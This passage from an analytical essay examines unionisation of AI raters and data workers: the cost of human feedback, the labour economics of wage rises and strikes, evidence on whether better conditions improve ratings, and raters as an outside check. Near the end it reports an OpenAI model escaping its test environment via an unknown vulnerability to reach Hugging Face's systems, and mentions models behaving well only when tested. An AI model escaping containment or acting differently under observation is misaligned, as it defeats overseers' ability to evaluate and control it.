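On the other hand, unions would need far fewer signatures. In Silva's study, five technology companies used at least 30 data work suppliers between them. Clients also have some experience checking contractors. Amazon screens the labelling firms in its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity and the use of non-disclosure agreements, though apparently not for working conditions. Inspectors could use the records that clients' software already keeps, such as the time each person spends on an item. For freelancers who work at home, inspectors could check payments and account closures instead of visiting a workplace.

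Unions might do best to start with a company that has already made some of these promises. Anthropic, for instance, says its procurement contracts include wellness standards for crowd workers. It could let a union enforce those standards without accepting any new ones.

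## What bargaining would do to the cost and continuity of human feedback

If unions won agreements that bound AI companies, those companies would almost certainly pay more for human feedback. They could afford to, because they spend far more on computers than on people, but that doesn't oblige them to pay more. Raters' bargaining power depends mostly on how easily AI companies can replace them and how much damage a strike would do.

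### What AI companies spend on human data

No AI company appears to publish a separate figure for its spending on human data. In December 2025, The Verge's *Feeding the machine* reported that the industry had spent more than $10 billion on training data that year, most of it from about five companies. This was a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders, and only part of the spending was on ratings and comparisons.

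Companies that supply human feedback are growing fast. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, now hires lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade AI answers. Hornstein and Weinberg reported in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake's annualised revenue from this work rose from $550 million to nearly $1 billion.

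AI companies spend much more on computing than on human feedback. Anthropic alone spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). All of Mercor's clients together paid it about 7% of that amount in the same six months. TechSpot reported that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft. The Microsoft payments were probably largely for computing. If five companies had split the $10 billion for training data equally, each would have spent about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research and development.

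People would be the larger expense if AI companies also paid for the ordinary text that models learn from before anyone rates their answers. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated the cost of having people write this text from scratch for 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that writers would type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, which works out at about $2 per thousand words.

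Even at this price, each model's text would have cost at least ten times as much as its training run, including 300 times as much for GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3. The assumptions are deliberately low. By the same method, the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560 to write, whereas its 15th edition cost $32 million. For three of the ten companies that Kandpal and Raffel compared, the bill would have exceeded a year's revenue.

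AI companies took most of this text from the web without paying, and a raters' union has no claim to payment for it. The union can bargain only over the much smaller amount that companies already pay for work they commission.

### What a wage rise adds to the price

The cost of one finished item, such as a comparison of two chatbot answers, depends on four things:

cost per item = wage × time × raters per item × contractor's markup

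If raters earn $15 an hour and take 10 minutes per item, five raters judge each item, and the contractor charges the client 1.6 times what it pays in wages, each item costs the client $15 × 1/6 × 5 × 1.6 = $20. A 30% raise would bring the wage to $19.50 and the price to $26, so a million items would cost the client $6 million more. In early 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every three hours.

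Only $3.75 of the extra $6 per item goes to the raters. The contractor keeps the other $2.25 because its markup is a percentage of wages. If it raised its price only by the amount of the extra wages, the item would cost the client $23.75. A client that took part in the negotiations could insist on this.

The markup assumed in the example is close to Mercor's. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its workers, which implies a markup of 1.5, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese article on documents seen by The Information. Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 46% in 2027. If it reached 46% only by charging more for the same labour, its prices would rise by 24%, nearly as much as the wage rise in the example would raise them. Mercor instead expects the improvement to come from growth and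 from changes in what it sells.

Mercor would struggle to absorb a 30% pay rise, since its gross margin would fall from 33% to about 13%. Its clients could cover it far more easily. Raising pay by that much for everyone who worked through Mercor in the first half of 2026 would have cost roughly $123 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure.

A client can also offset the cost of a wage rise without cutting wages. In the example, the client could bring the price back to $20 by allowing less than eight minutes per item instead of ten. Using four raters instead of five would bring it down to $20.80. A union that negotiated only over hourly pay could therefore win a rise but see its members made to work faster. Clients usually set the time limits, and Google's raters already had too little time to check some answers.

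### Why a small share of the cost is not enough

It is tempting to conclude that raters are in a strong position because they cost AI companies so little. The economists Alfred Marshall and John Hicks worked out when this is true. Employers want workers for the sake of what they produce, so economists call the demand for labour a derived demand. Under the Hicks–Marshall rules, a wage rise costs workers more of their jobs if:

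1. The employer can easily replace them with machines or other workers.
2. Customers buy much less of the product when its price goes up.
3. The employer can buy more of the replacements without driving up their price.
4. Wages make up a large share of the product's cost.

Hicks showed that the fourth rule has an exception, and it matters a great deal for raters. It appears in the formula for the elasticity of demand for labour, which is roughly the percentage change in the amount of work employers buy when wages rise by 1%:

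elasticity = −[(1 − s)σ + sη]

Here s is labour's share of the cost, σ (sigma) measures how easily the employer can substitute something else for labour, and η (eta) measures how strongly customers react to the product's price. The formula leaves out the third rule because it assumes that the employer can buy any amount of other inputs at a constant price.

The table shows the elasticity for two assumed values of s and σ, with η set at 1.

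| | Labour is 2% of the cost | Labour is 50% of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor substitutes (σ = 0.3) | −0.31 | −0.65 |
| Good substitutes (σ = 3) | −2.96 | −2.00 |

Workers who are hard to replace are less likely to lose work after a wage rise if their pay is a small share of the company's costs. If raters account for 2% of the cost of an AI service, a 30% wage rise makes the service only 0.6% more expensive. Customers will hardly notice, so the company has little reason to cut the raters' work.

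When good substitutes for human ratings exist, the ratings' small share of total costs no longer helps workers and even hurts them slightly. A manager who can replace a $20 rating with an equally good one for a cent will do so, however small the rating budget is compared with the computing bill. In general, a smaller share helps workers only if σ is lower than η.

If these elasticities held throughout a 30% pay rise, raters with poor substitutes would lose about 8% of their hours but earn 20% more in total. Raters with good substitutes would lose 54% of their hours and 40% of their total earnings. The true share may be higher than 2%, but a share of 5% would change the elasticities only slightly, to −0.34 and −2.90.

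The effect of bargaining on cost and continuity depends mostly on σ, which nobody appears to have measured for human feedback. It also depends on how many workers the union covers. A client can easily replace one contractor's raters with another's, but not if the same agreement covers both groups.

### Automated raters and automatic checks

By Lambert's figures, human comparisons cost at least a hundred times as much as AI ones, so a wage rise hardly changes the gap. If an automated rater could do the job in the example equally well, the client would already have switched to it when the human price was $20.

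Higher wages have more effect on jobs that are not yet worth automating. Suppose building and testing an automated rater for a new task costs $5 million. The rater would pay for itself after about 250,000 items if human raters charged $20 per item, and after about 192,000 if they charged $26. A wage rise would therefore lead clients to automate some smaller projects and automate large ones sooner.

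The largest developers still pay for human judgements even though AI feedback costs much less. NVIDIA, for example, has trained its Nemotron models with a mix of AI feedback and human preferences from Scale AI. Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects them to add human feedback as their projects grow. If the price of human ratings rose, small developers would probably be the first to stop buying them, but large developers account for most of the spending.

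This evidence could go out of date during a single union contract. Lambert notes that human labour costs about the same from year to year, while AI models get better at judging and cheaper for a given level of performance. A client that can't replace its raters with AI at the start of a two-year agreement like the one at Accenture might be able to by the end.

Computers can also produce some comparisons without an AI judge. In mathematics, a correct answer and an incorrect one already form a pair. For an instruction such as starting every sentence with the letter g, a developer can ask a model for one poem with the rule and one without it, then mark the one that follows the rule as better.

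Computers can check much of the work of mathematicians and programmers, but this does not seem to have weakened these workers' bargaining position. Lambert reports that clients have to book them weeks ahead. The likely reason is that developers now want people mainly for prompts and for problems at the limit of what models can do. Automatic checks replaced people who judged answers and increased the demand for people who could write difficult questions.

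Training environments, which are simulated software where a model learns by completing tasks, could have a similar effect. 茄子 reports that some researchers think these environments could replace human feedback in some settings, and that Mercor announced in July 2026 that it was buying Deeptune, a company that designs them. People still have to decide which tasks are realistic and what counts as completing them, although AI could take over more of this work too.

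### Other suppliers

A contractor's raters also compete with those at other contractors. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* reports that Mercor benefited when AI companies left Scale AI over Meta's stake in it. Rival developers worried that their plans might leak to Meta. Buteau writes in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* that neutrality became part of what a supplier sells. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, described labelling companies as "not absolutely crucial" to the AI sector and noted that their clients had cut spending at times.

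Switching suppliers is harder for some clients than others. Lambert writes that good suppliers are short of people and give priority to clients with large budgets or famous names, so a small developer may have to wait. The third Hicks–Marshall rule also applies, because if several large clients left a unionised supplier at the same time, they would compete for the same specialists elsewhere and push up the price.

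Suppliers are optimistic about demand. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. Foody had a strong incentive to say this while announcing a $750 million investment in Mercor, but the company's revenue is consistent with the claim.

However, growth doesn't show that clients would accept higher wages. Even when demand is growing quickly, it can fall sharply if the price rises. Mercor was growing fast in November 2025, when it replaced a project for Meta with similar work at lower pay.

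### Routine rating, expertise and rare languages

Different groups of data workers therefore have very different bargaining power. The table gives a rough judgement of each group's power, assuming the union covers one large contractor.

| Work | What could replace it | Likely loss of work after a large pay rise |
|---|---|---|
| Routine comparisons of chatbot answers | Automated raters, or people at other contractors | Large |
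| Difficult problems in mathematics and coding | Problems that AI writes, or specialists elsewhere if they are free | Small for now |
| Judgements in medicine or law | Rubrics that experts write and an AI applies | Small per rubric, though each rubric replaces many judgements |
| Ratings in a rare language | Very few people, or automated raters that know the language less well | Small, unless the client gives up on the language |

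Rubrics reduce the hours that experts work but may let them charge more per hour. Suppose a doctor charges $150 to write a rubric and an AI uses it to score 1,000 answers. The doctor's fee comes to 15 cents per answer, and doubling it would add only another 15 cents, so the client would have little reason to choose a worse doctor to save money. If doctors scored all 1,000 answers themselves, doubling their hourly rate would cost the client far more.

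Raters who speak rare languages may have little bargaining power even when a client can't replace them. A client that earns little from Amharic speakers, for example, can refuse to pay its Amharic raters more and let the quality of the service decline instead. These raters would be in a stronger position if a court or regulator required the client to maintain that quality, as the petitioners in the Tigray case want Kenya's High Court to do for moderation.

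A union of specialists and routine raters could use the specialists' stronger position to win better terms for everyone, but the specialists would have to risk their own income.

### Live moderation and stored feedback

Moderators can't review posts before they are published, so during a one-day strike, the posts that would have gone to the strikers must wait, go to other moderators or be left to automated filters. The strikers can clear the backlog the next day, but by then people may have seen a violent video that a moderator would have removed within minutes.

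Human feedback is less urgent because developers can keep some in reserve. Suppose a team uses 10,000 comparisons a day and has 50,000 in reserve. During a three-day strike, it could use 30,000 of them without interrupting training. If the raters then produced 12,000 a day, they would replace those 30,000 in 15 days, and the strike would have cost the client almost nothing. A two-week strike would leave the team without new comparisons for nine days.

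The right size for a reserve depends on the kind of feedback. Prompts, rubrics and examples of good answers can be stored for later use because they don't have to come from the newest version of a model. Preference comparisons go out of date because an old model's answers may train the reward model to spot mistakes that the newer model no longer makes. Lambert says the answers only need to come from the current family of models, so a few weeks' supply may stay useful, but a year's supply probably won't.

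Meta collected preference data for Llama 2, released in 2023, in 14 stages. Raters on a project like that could disrupt it more by stopping work at the start of a new stage than during a quiet month. Adversarial testing just before a release also leaves little room for delay, because it can't begin until the model has been built.

A short strike can also cause a longer delay. Contractors schedule their specialists weeks or months ahead, so a programmer who misses a week on one project may already be booked on another the next week. The first client might then wait much longer than a week.

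The cost of a strike is hard to estimate. If one left 1% of Anthropic's computing capacity unused for a week, the waste would be about $3.5 million at the company's rate of spending in early 2026. Engineers would normally give the computers other work, so the direct loss would be smaller. Delaying a model's release could cost a company far more. The company could avoid the delay by releasing the model with less human feedback, but that would risk making the model worse or less safe.

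### What clients already lose without strikes

Ordinary staff turnover may use up more working time than strikes, though strikes are easier to notice. If a contractor has 1,000 raters, half of them leave every year, and each replacement needs 20 days of training, about what Sama's moderators needed, then the contractor loses 10,000 working days a year to training. That is twice as many as it would lose if every rater went on strike for a week.

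If a collective agreement halved the number of workers who left, it would save 5,000 days, enough to make up for a week-long strike every year. This is plausible because the economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff found in the 1980s that unionised American workers were less likely to quit than similar workers without a union, even at the same pay. Nobody appears to have tested this among data workers, and an agreement can't keep people in jobs that the client has abolished.

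Clients' decisions have caused the largest interruptions so far. Even if every union member at Covalen had joined every strike in 2026, the lost work would have equalled only about two days' work by the Sama employees who received redundancy notices that spring. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a cyberattack in March 2026 and had not resumed by late July, according to 茄子. That interruption probably lasted longer than any data workers' strike on record.

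But counting days understates the harm strikes do. A client that changes supplier can choose a convenient moment, find replacements first and reduce the total work if it needs less. Google gave Appen two months' notice. Strikers choose the worst moment for the client, so a day lost to a strike can do more harm.

The AI companies that left Scale after Meta's investment had not planned for it and had to move their projects quickly. Yet they kept releasing models, which suggests that a large developer could also cope with a long strike at one contractor. A strike at several contractors would be much harder to manage, but no union has yet organised one in data work.

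Clients can protect themselves against strikes by paying a second supplier or keeping an automated rater ready. This costs money even if nobody strikes, and it makes any later strike less effective. A union that threatens to stop work too often could therefore speed up the automation it wants to prevent.

A collective agreement can reduce this risk. American unions commonly promise not to strike while their contract is in force, and German law imposes a similar duty on matters the agreement covers. A client could then plan a six-week project knowing its raters won't strike halfway through. In return, the union could ask for a minimum volume of work or several months' notice before the client leaves. They would also have to agree on an end date, which the union would want just before a major model release and the client just after it.

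## Whether better conditions produce better feedback

Raters probably give better feedback when they have more time to check an answer or clearer instructions for judging it. Higher pay has a less reliable effect, and a bitter labour dispute can make feedback worse.

No published study appears to have compared unionised raters with non-unionised ones, so all the evidence is indirect. The table shows how well each kind of evidence isolates a cause and how closely the work studied resembles rating AI answers.

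| Evidence | Does it isolate a cause? | How close is the work to rating AI answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on pay for small online tasks | Yes, because researchers set the pay at random | Fairly close, but the tasks were short and had right answers |
| A survey of American data workers | No | Very close |
| A theory of how strain could bias raters | No, because nobody has tested it | Very close |
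| Studies of tyre factories and hospitals | Partly | Distant |

### What higher pay does

In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published two experiments run on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one, about 600 workers put sets of traffic-camera pictures in chronological order for between nothing and ten cents a set. Those who were paid more sorted more sets but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, so they felt underpaid, as lower-paid workers did. In the other experiment, workers searched puzzles for hidden words, and those paid per finished puzzle did better work for less money than those paid per word.

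Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, find the first result unsurprising. Someone paid a fixed amount per task makes more money by doing each one just well enough and moving on to the next, even if the rate is higher.

However, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that higher pay can improve accuracy. They asked 1,000 workers to proofread a short article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. Everyone earned 50 cents. Some workers got an extra dollar however many mistakes they found, and others got it only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. Both groups found about 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. The conditional bonus was cheaper because not everyone earned it.

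This is a small gain for three times the pay. If the effect were proportional, a 30% raise would help workers find about 0.2 more of the 20 mistakes, an improvement of one percentage point. Raters may respond differently, but a large jump in accuracy from a normal pay rise seems unlikely.

Part of the gain probably came from workers' fear that the client would reject their work, since those with more money at stake had more reason to worry. When the researchers promised to pay anyone who found at least one mistake, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average. This is awkward for unions, because protection against unfair rejection could also make some workers less careful. But the promise made no significant difference to workers who could earn the conditional bonus, so a union could ask for secure basic pay plus a fair bonus for accuracy.

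Whether higher pay helps also depends on the task. In a second experiment, with 800 workers, it helped people tell whether two pictures were identical. But performance bonuses did little to help workers transcribe handwriting, where they already got 95% of words right. Bonuses also didn't help with recordings of heavily accented speech, although accuracy there was only 75%. Workers who spent longer on these two tasks did no better, so extra effort could achieve little.

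Rating chatbot answers probably includes both kinds of task. A rater who tries harder can check whether a quotation is real, but may not get any better at deciding which of two jokes is funnier. Ho and colleagues suggest that clients run a small pilot to see whether people who take longer do better work.

Pay cuts may do more harm than pay rises do good. Yin and colleagues gave workers two spot-the-difference puzzles in a row, each with five differences to find. The size of the bonus had no clear effect when it stayed the same for both puzzles. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 found about 0.8 fewer differences in the second puzzle than workers who kept the higher bonus. A fall from 8 cents to 4 had no clear effect. Mercor's pay cut of about 24% on its work for Meta was proportionally smaller than either of these, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the cut damaged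 the ratings.

Higher pay may help more by keeping experienced people than by improving their performance. In *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, Auer, Behrend and colleagues hired 359 Mechanical Turk workers for a study with several sessions. Pay had no substantial effect on the workers' performance but did affect how many dropped out. On a rating project that lasts for months, the people who stay have had more time to learn the guidelines.

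Clients can also influence quality without spending anything. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012), about 2,500 workers labelled medical images. Those who were told that they were marking tumour cells for medical researchers labelled more images, with no clear change in quality. Workers who were told that their labels would be thrown away did worse work. AI companies often hide their names and purposes from annotators, which makes it harder to tell them why the work matters.

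### Time limits and unclear instructions

The Alphabet Workers Union and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and shared it through workers' networks. People with complaints were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may not hold for all American data workers. But the respondents worked for 28 companies, so the problems were not limited to one contractor.

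About 69% of respondents had target times for their tasks, and more than half of these people said the targets were often too short for accurate work. One Telus rater said they had five minutes to check YouTube videos that could last three hours. Another recalled a manager saying that they would lose their jobs if they didn't work faster, because the contractor had not yet won the project.

More than 60% of the raters had skipped tasks or passed them on because of the time limits, and a third did so every week. This could bias the feedback even if every completed rating is correct. For example, if raters skip the longest answers, the reward model learns mostly from shorter ones.

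The instructions were often poor as well. Only 14% of respondents said it was completely clear what they had to do to remain in good standing, while 36% found it very unclear. According to the summary, 87% regularly got tasks without enough training, but that figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". 46% said it happened several times a week or more.

One fact checker guessed that bad instructions caused 75% of all poor or unusable work. This guess doesn't show how much accuracy would improve with better instructions, but higher pay would not fix the instructions. In late 2024, Google stopped encouraging its raters to skip answers that required expertise they lacked and told them to rate the parts they understood. Higher pay would not enable a rater with no medical training to judge a treatment plan reliably.

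The survey shows only that raters believe they need more time, because it did not measure accuracy. The proofreading experiment gives this belief some support, since participants found about 0.4 more mistakes for each extra minute they spent. But careful people may simply have worked more slowly.

Speed does little harm in some very simple tasks, such as spotting a dog in a photograph. In one experiment, researchers showed workers images for a tenth of a second each and asked them to press a key when they saw one of a particular kind. Individual workers made more errors, but an algorithm could correct for these by combining several people's answers. The same method would not catch a false claim that looks true until someone checks it.

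### Three good raters or five ordinary ones

If better conditions make each rater more accurate, a client may need fewer raters per item. Suppose each rater is right with probability *p*, makes mistakes independently of the others, and chooses between two answers. A majority is then right with these probabilities:

three raters: 3p² − 2p³

five raters: 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The table applies these formulas to the earlier example, in which five raters paid $15 an hour cost the client $20 per item. The other rows use three raters after a 30% pay rise.

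| Raters | Each rater is right | Hourly wage | The majority is right | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 70% | $15 | 83.7% | $20 |
| Three | 70% | $19.50 | 78.4% | $15.60 |
| Three | 72% | $19.50 | 80.9% | $15.60 |
| Three | 75% | $19.50 | 84.4% | $15.60 |

If accuracy rises from 70% to 75% with the raise, the client gets slightly better judgements for 22% less money. Below the break-even accuracy of about 74.4%, the client still saves money but gets worse judgements than before.

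These levels of accuracy are realistic. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports that annotators agreed with one another 76% of the time at OpenAI and 63% at Anthropic. If every comparison had a right answer and annotators made mistakes independently, each would be right about 86% and 75% of the time, respectively. In practice, some of the disagreement reflects differences in taste.

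The pay experiments suggest that a 30% raise alone would achieve much less than the required increase of more than four points. The raise would probably have to come with better training, clearer guidelines or lower staff turnover. The client also needs only 60% as much labour, so two in five raters could lose this work. A union would have good reason to ask for guaranteed hours before agreeing to the change.

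The union could also bargain for more time per item instead of higher pay. At the old wage, three raters could each spend almost 17 minutes on an item, instead of ten, for the same $20.

### When raters make the same mistake

The calculation above assumes that raters make mistakes independently. But raters who work for the same contractor share guidelines and deadlines, so they can easily get the same items wrong.

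Suppose one in five items contains a false claim that sounds right and takes 15 minutes to check. With only ten minutes, each rater judges these items correctly 20% of the time and the other items correctly 82.5% of the time. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right only about 78% of the time, compared with 83.7% before. Adding more raters can't raise this much above 80%, because most of them would still get the difficult items wrong.

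Now suppose the client uses three raters and gives each almost 17 minutes. If the extra time raises their accuracy on the difficult items to 60%, the majority is right about 86% of the time at the same cost. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why giving raters more time to check can improve accuracy more than adding raters.

Paying raters to agree with one another could make shared mistakes worse. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* reports an experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting their colleagues' answers. This works if most raters are right, because a rater trying to predict the majority has a reason to look for the right answer. But if most raters are likely to fall for a false claim, one who spots it can lose money by saying so.

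A union could also make raters' judgements less independent, because its members talk to one another and may share strong opinions, especially about AI. In the American survey, 52% of respondents thought they were training AI to replace other people's jobs. If a chatbot gave two answers about whether companies should automate work, raters who think this might all prefer the one more critical of automation, for reasons largely unrelated to accuracy.

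The need for independent ratings is a weak reason to stop raters from talking, as GlobalLogic tried to do. Discussion helps them interpret unclear guidelines the same way, and a client can have them record their ratings separately before they discuss the difficult cases.

### Whether distress changes what raters prefer

Distressing work could also push raters' preferences in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people under long-term strain may come to prefer chatbot answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. This is a hypothesis, and they have not measured the effect. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and nobody has shown that it applies to preference comparisons.

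In their model, a small shift in some raters' choices could affect the reward model. Suppose 20% of comparisons come from raters under strain, who choose the comforting answer 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. If raters would normally be split evenly, the comforting answer is chosen 53% of the time, and the reward model scores it about 0.12 points higher than the alternative.

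Training can turn this small advantage into a large one. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the AI close to its earlier behaviour. With a λ of 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift, since they would lean the same way. Their answers would also contain less information than their number suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey statistics:

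effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of raters, n is the number in each group that shares working conditions, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between judgements within a group. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the real correlation among people who rate AI answers, so the true number could be much higher or lower than 48.

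AI companies could test the hypothesis with their own records by checking whether raters choose comforting answers more often after weeks of disturbing material. If raters do, limits on exposure like those in the global alliance's protocols would improve the feedback as well as protect the raters.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Some data workers secretly get a chatbot to do the work. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked a few dozen Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33 to 46% had used one. In a later study they estimated the share at about 30%. That share fell by roughly half when they asked people not to use chatbots and made it harder, for example by blocking copy and paste. The chatbot summaries were good but resembled one another.

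That similarity is a problem for a client that wants several opinions. Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time, but two of them submit answers from the same chatbot, which is also right 70% of the time. The majority is then right 78.4% of the time, the same as with three independent raters, even though the client has paid for five. If a third rater also uses the chatbot, its answer is always the majority answer.

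Workers' use of chatbots is hard to detect when they only choose between A and B, because there is no text to examine. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes comparing workers' answers with a chatbot's. If two workers agree with each other more than the chatbot's answers can explain, they are probably contributing something of their own. Researchers were still worried about the problem in June 2026, when *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed people who run crowdsourcing studies about whether they had caught workers using chatbots and what they had done with the data.

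It is unclear whether better conditions would reduce raters' use of chatbots to do their work. Short deadlines and low rates per task tempt workers to use a chatbot, but a higher rate per task also increases what a dishonest worker can earn with one. Hourly pay with enough time for each task removes more of the temptation, and a rater with a secure job has more to lose by cheating.

### Disputes at a tyre factory

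Evidence from other industries helps separate the effect of having a union from the effect of a dispute with one. The most dramatic case is a dispute at Bridgestone/Firestone's tyre factory in Decatur, Illinois.

In early 1994 the company demanded 12-hour shifts that alternated between day and night, and 30% lower pay for new employees. Workers went on strike in July, and the company hired replacements. The strikers offered to return in May 1995, but the two sides did not agree on a contract until December 1996.

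In *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations* (2004), Krueger and Mas compared tyres from the Decatur factory with tyres from other factories and other years. Tyres made in Decatur during the labour dispute were about 15 times as likely to lead to a compensation claim as those from other factories, according to *Labor Dispute Caused Poor Quality Products*, NBER's summary of an earlier version of the paper. The economists estimated that the additional defects killed more than 40 people.

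Untrained replacements were only part of the explanation. Defects were most common in early 1994, before the strike, and around the start of 1996, when replacements worked alongside returning strikers. A unionised factory in Quebec, where the law bans replacement workers, had a six-month strike without similar problems. This suggests that the bitterness in Decatur did more damage than the union or the strike. The new shifts may also have contributed, because tired workers make more mistakes.

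The comparison with data work is loose, and Krueger and Mas warn against applying their results to other settings. Still, some data workers have felt similar resentment. The Accenture team had to train its own replacements, and GlobalLogic's raters feared that their ratings were training an automated rater to take their jobs. If such workers become careless, the client may not notice until long after it has trained a model on their ratings, much as the tyres failed years after they left the factory.

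### Nurses' strikes and nurses' unions

Hospitals provide separate evidence on strikes and on unions. In *Do Strikes Kill?*, Gruber and Kleiner (2012) compared patients at New York State hospitals where nurses were on strike with patients at nearby hospitals. Patients admitted during a strike were 18.3% more likely to die in hospital and 5.7% more likely to be readmitted within 30 days.

Gruber and Kleiner studied 50 strikes at 43 hospitals. They found that patients admitted before or after a strike did no worse than usual, and that hospitals that hired replacement nurses had no better results than those that didn't. The replacements may not have known the hospitals' routines well enough to match the striking nurses' care.

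A strike by content moderators could do similar harm. When the workers who rate AI outputs strike, most of the risk comes from how the client responds. If the client brings in people who don't know the guidelines instead of waiting for its usual raters, the new ratings may be worse than none.

Unions seem to be much better for patients than strikes are. Dube, Kaplan and Thompson (2016), in *Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes*, compared Californian hospitals where nurses had voted for a union with hospitals where they had voted against one. The unionised hospitals did better on 12 of 13 measures of patients' health that nursing could affect. Hospitals whose quality was already falling were more likely to hold a vote, but the unionised ones still did better after the economists accounted for this. Another Californian study, *Do Unionized Registered Nurses Reduce AMI Mortality?*, found that deaths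 from heart attacks were 5.5% lower at hospitals with unionised nurses, though that is only a correlation.

The benefit does not appear everywhere. *Comparison of resident COVID-19 mortality between unionized and nonunionized private nursing homes* cites earlier research in which unionisation raised pay and reduced the number of employees but did not change the quality of care.

Nurses' unions often bargain over how many patients each nurse looks after. The closest equivalent for raters is how much time they have for each item. British employers, for example, don't have to negotiate over this. A union that could change deadlines and guidelines would probably improve feedback more than one that could only raise wages.

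### A test that AI companies could run

The method used for Californian hospitals would not yet work for raters because it requires many union votes, including some the union lost. The votes at Google's contractors were nearly unanimous, and too few other data workers have voted to make a comparison possible.

Without waiting for a union, a client could test whether better conditions improve feedback. It could mix questions that experts have already answered into the normal work and give half of the raters twice as much time. To reliably detect an improvement in accuracy from 70% to 75%, it would need about 1,250 judgements from each group, spread over many raters and questions. At the prices in the earlier example, these would cost about $15,000, plus the experts' fees. It could test clearer guidelines or longer breaks in the same way.

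AI companies may already have tested whether better working conditions produce better feedback, since they have good reason to find out how to get better ratings for their money. None appears to have published the results. A union could ask for any results during negotiations, or ask the client to run a test using questions both sides had approved.

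## Whether organised raters could act as an outside check on AI companies

Better working conditions may improve the ratings that an AI company buys, but the company can still ignore those ratings. To act as an outside check, raters would have to notice failures that the company misses or hides, and be able to act on them. They could probably do this for bad guidelines, rushed checks and misuse of private data, but they are badly placed to catch a dangerous model that behaves well while they are rating it.

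### What raters can and cannot see

Raters usually see the guidelines, the prompts and the model's answers, and they know how much time they get. Some also see private material, as the annotators of Meta's smart-glasses footage did. Raters can't look inside the model, read most of the company's test results or find out why managers decided to release it. Many don't know which model they are rating or what happens to their ratings.

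| Failure | Could raters notice it? |
|---|---|
| A guideline that lets unchecked medical claims pass | Yes, because they apply it |
| Deadlines too short for proper checking | Yes |
| Private footage that users did not expect anyone to watch | Yes, if it reaches their screens |
| A false public claim about how people review answers | Partly, because they know their own share of the process |
| A dangerous answer that appears once in 100,000 exchanges | Rarely alone, but possibly as a group |
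| A model that behaves well only when people are testing it | Almost never |
| Test results that the company leaves out of its reports | No |

Organised raters could detect patterns of dangerous answers that are too rare for one rater to recognise. An average worker on Anthropic's human feedback platforms has about 2,700 exchanges a year. If a model gave a certain dangerous answer once in 100,000 exchanges, that worker would have less than a 3% chance of seeing it in a year, and anyone who did see it would probably take it for a fluke. All 50,000 workers together would see it about 1,300 times. The company could find the pattern in its records if it looked. Raters could find it only by comparing notes, which non-disclosure agreements and bans on workplace chat discourage.

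Raters' guidelines and deadlines are better evidence of a company's failures than a model's bad answers, because they show what the company decided. Even a pattern of bad answers doesn't prove that the company has failed, since raters often see models before release, when the company still has time to correct them, and adversarial testers are supposed to make a model misbehave. Ed Stackhouse's warning about Bard was persuasive mainly because documents supported his account of the deadlines.

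Some of the most serious failures happen in settings that raters never see. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. It exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rater comparing the same model's chat answers would have seen no sign of this.

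### Three roles for a rater

How much independence a rater should have depends on what the rating is for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority.

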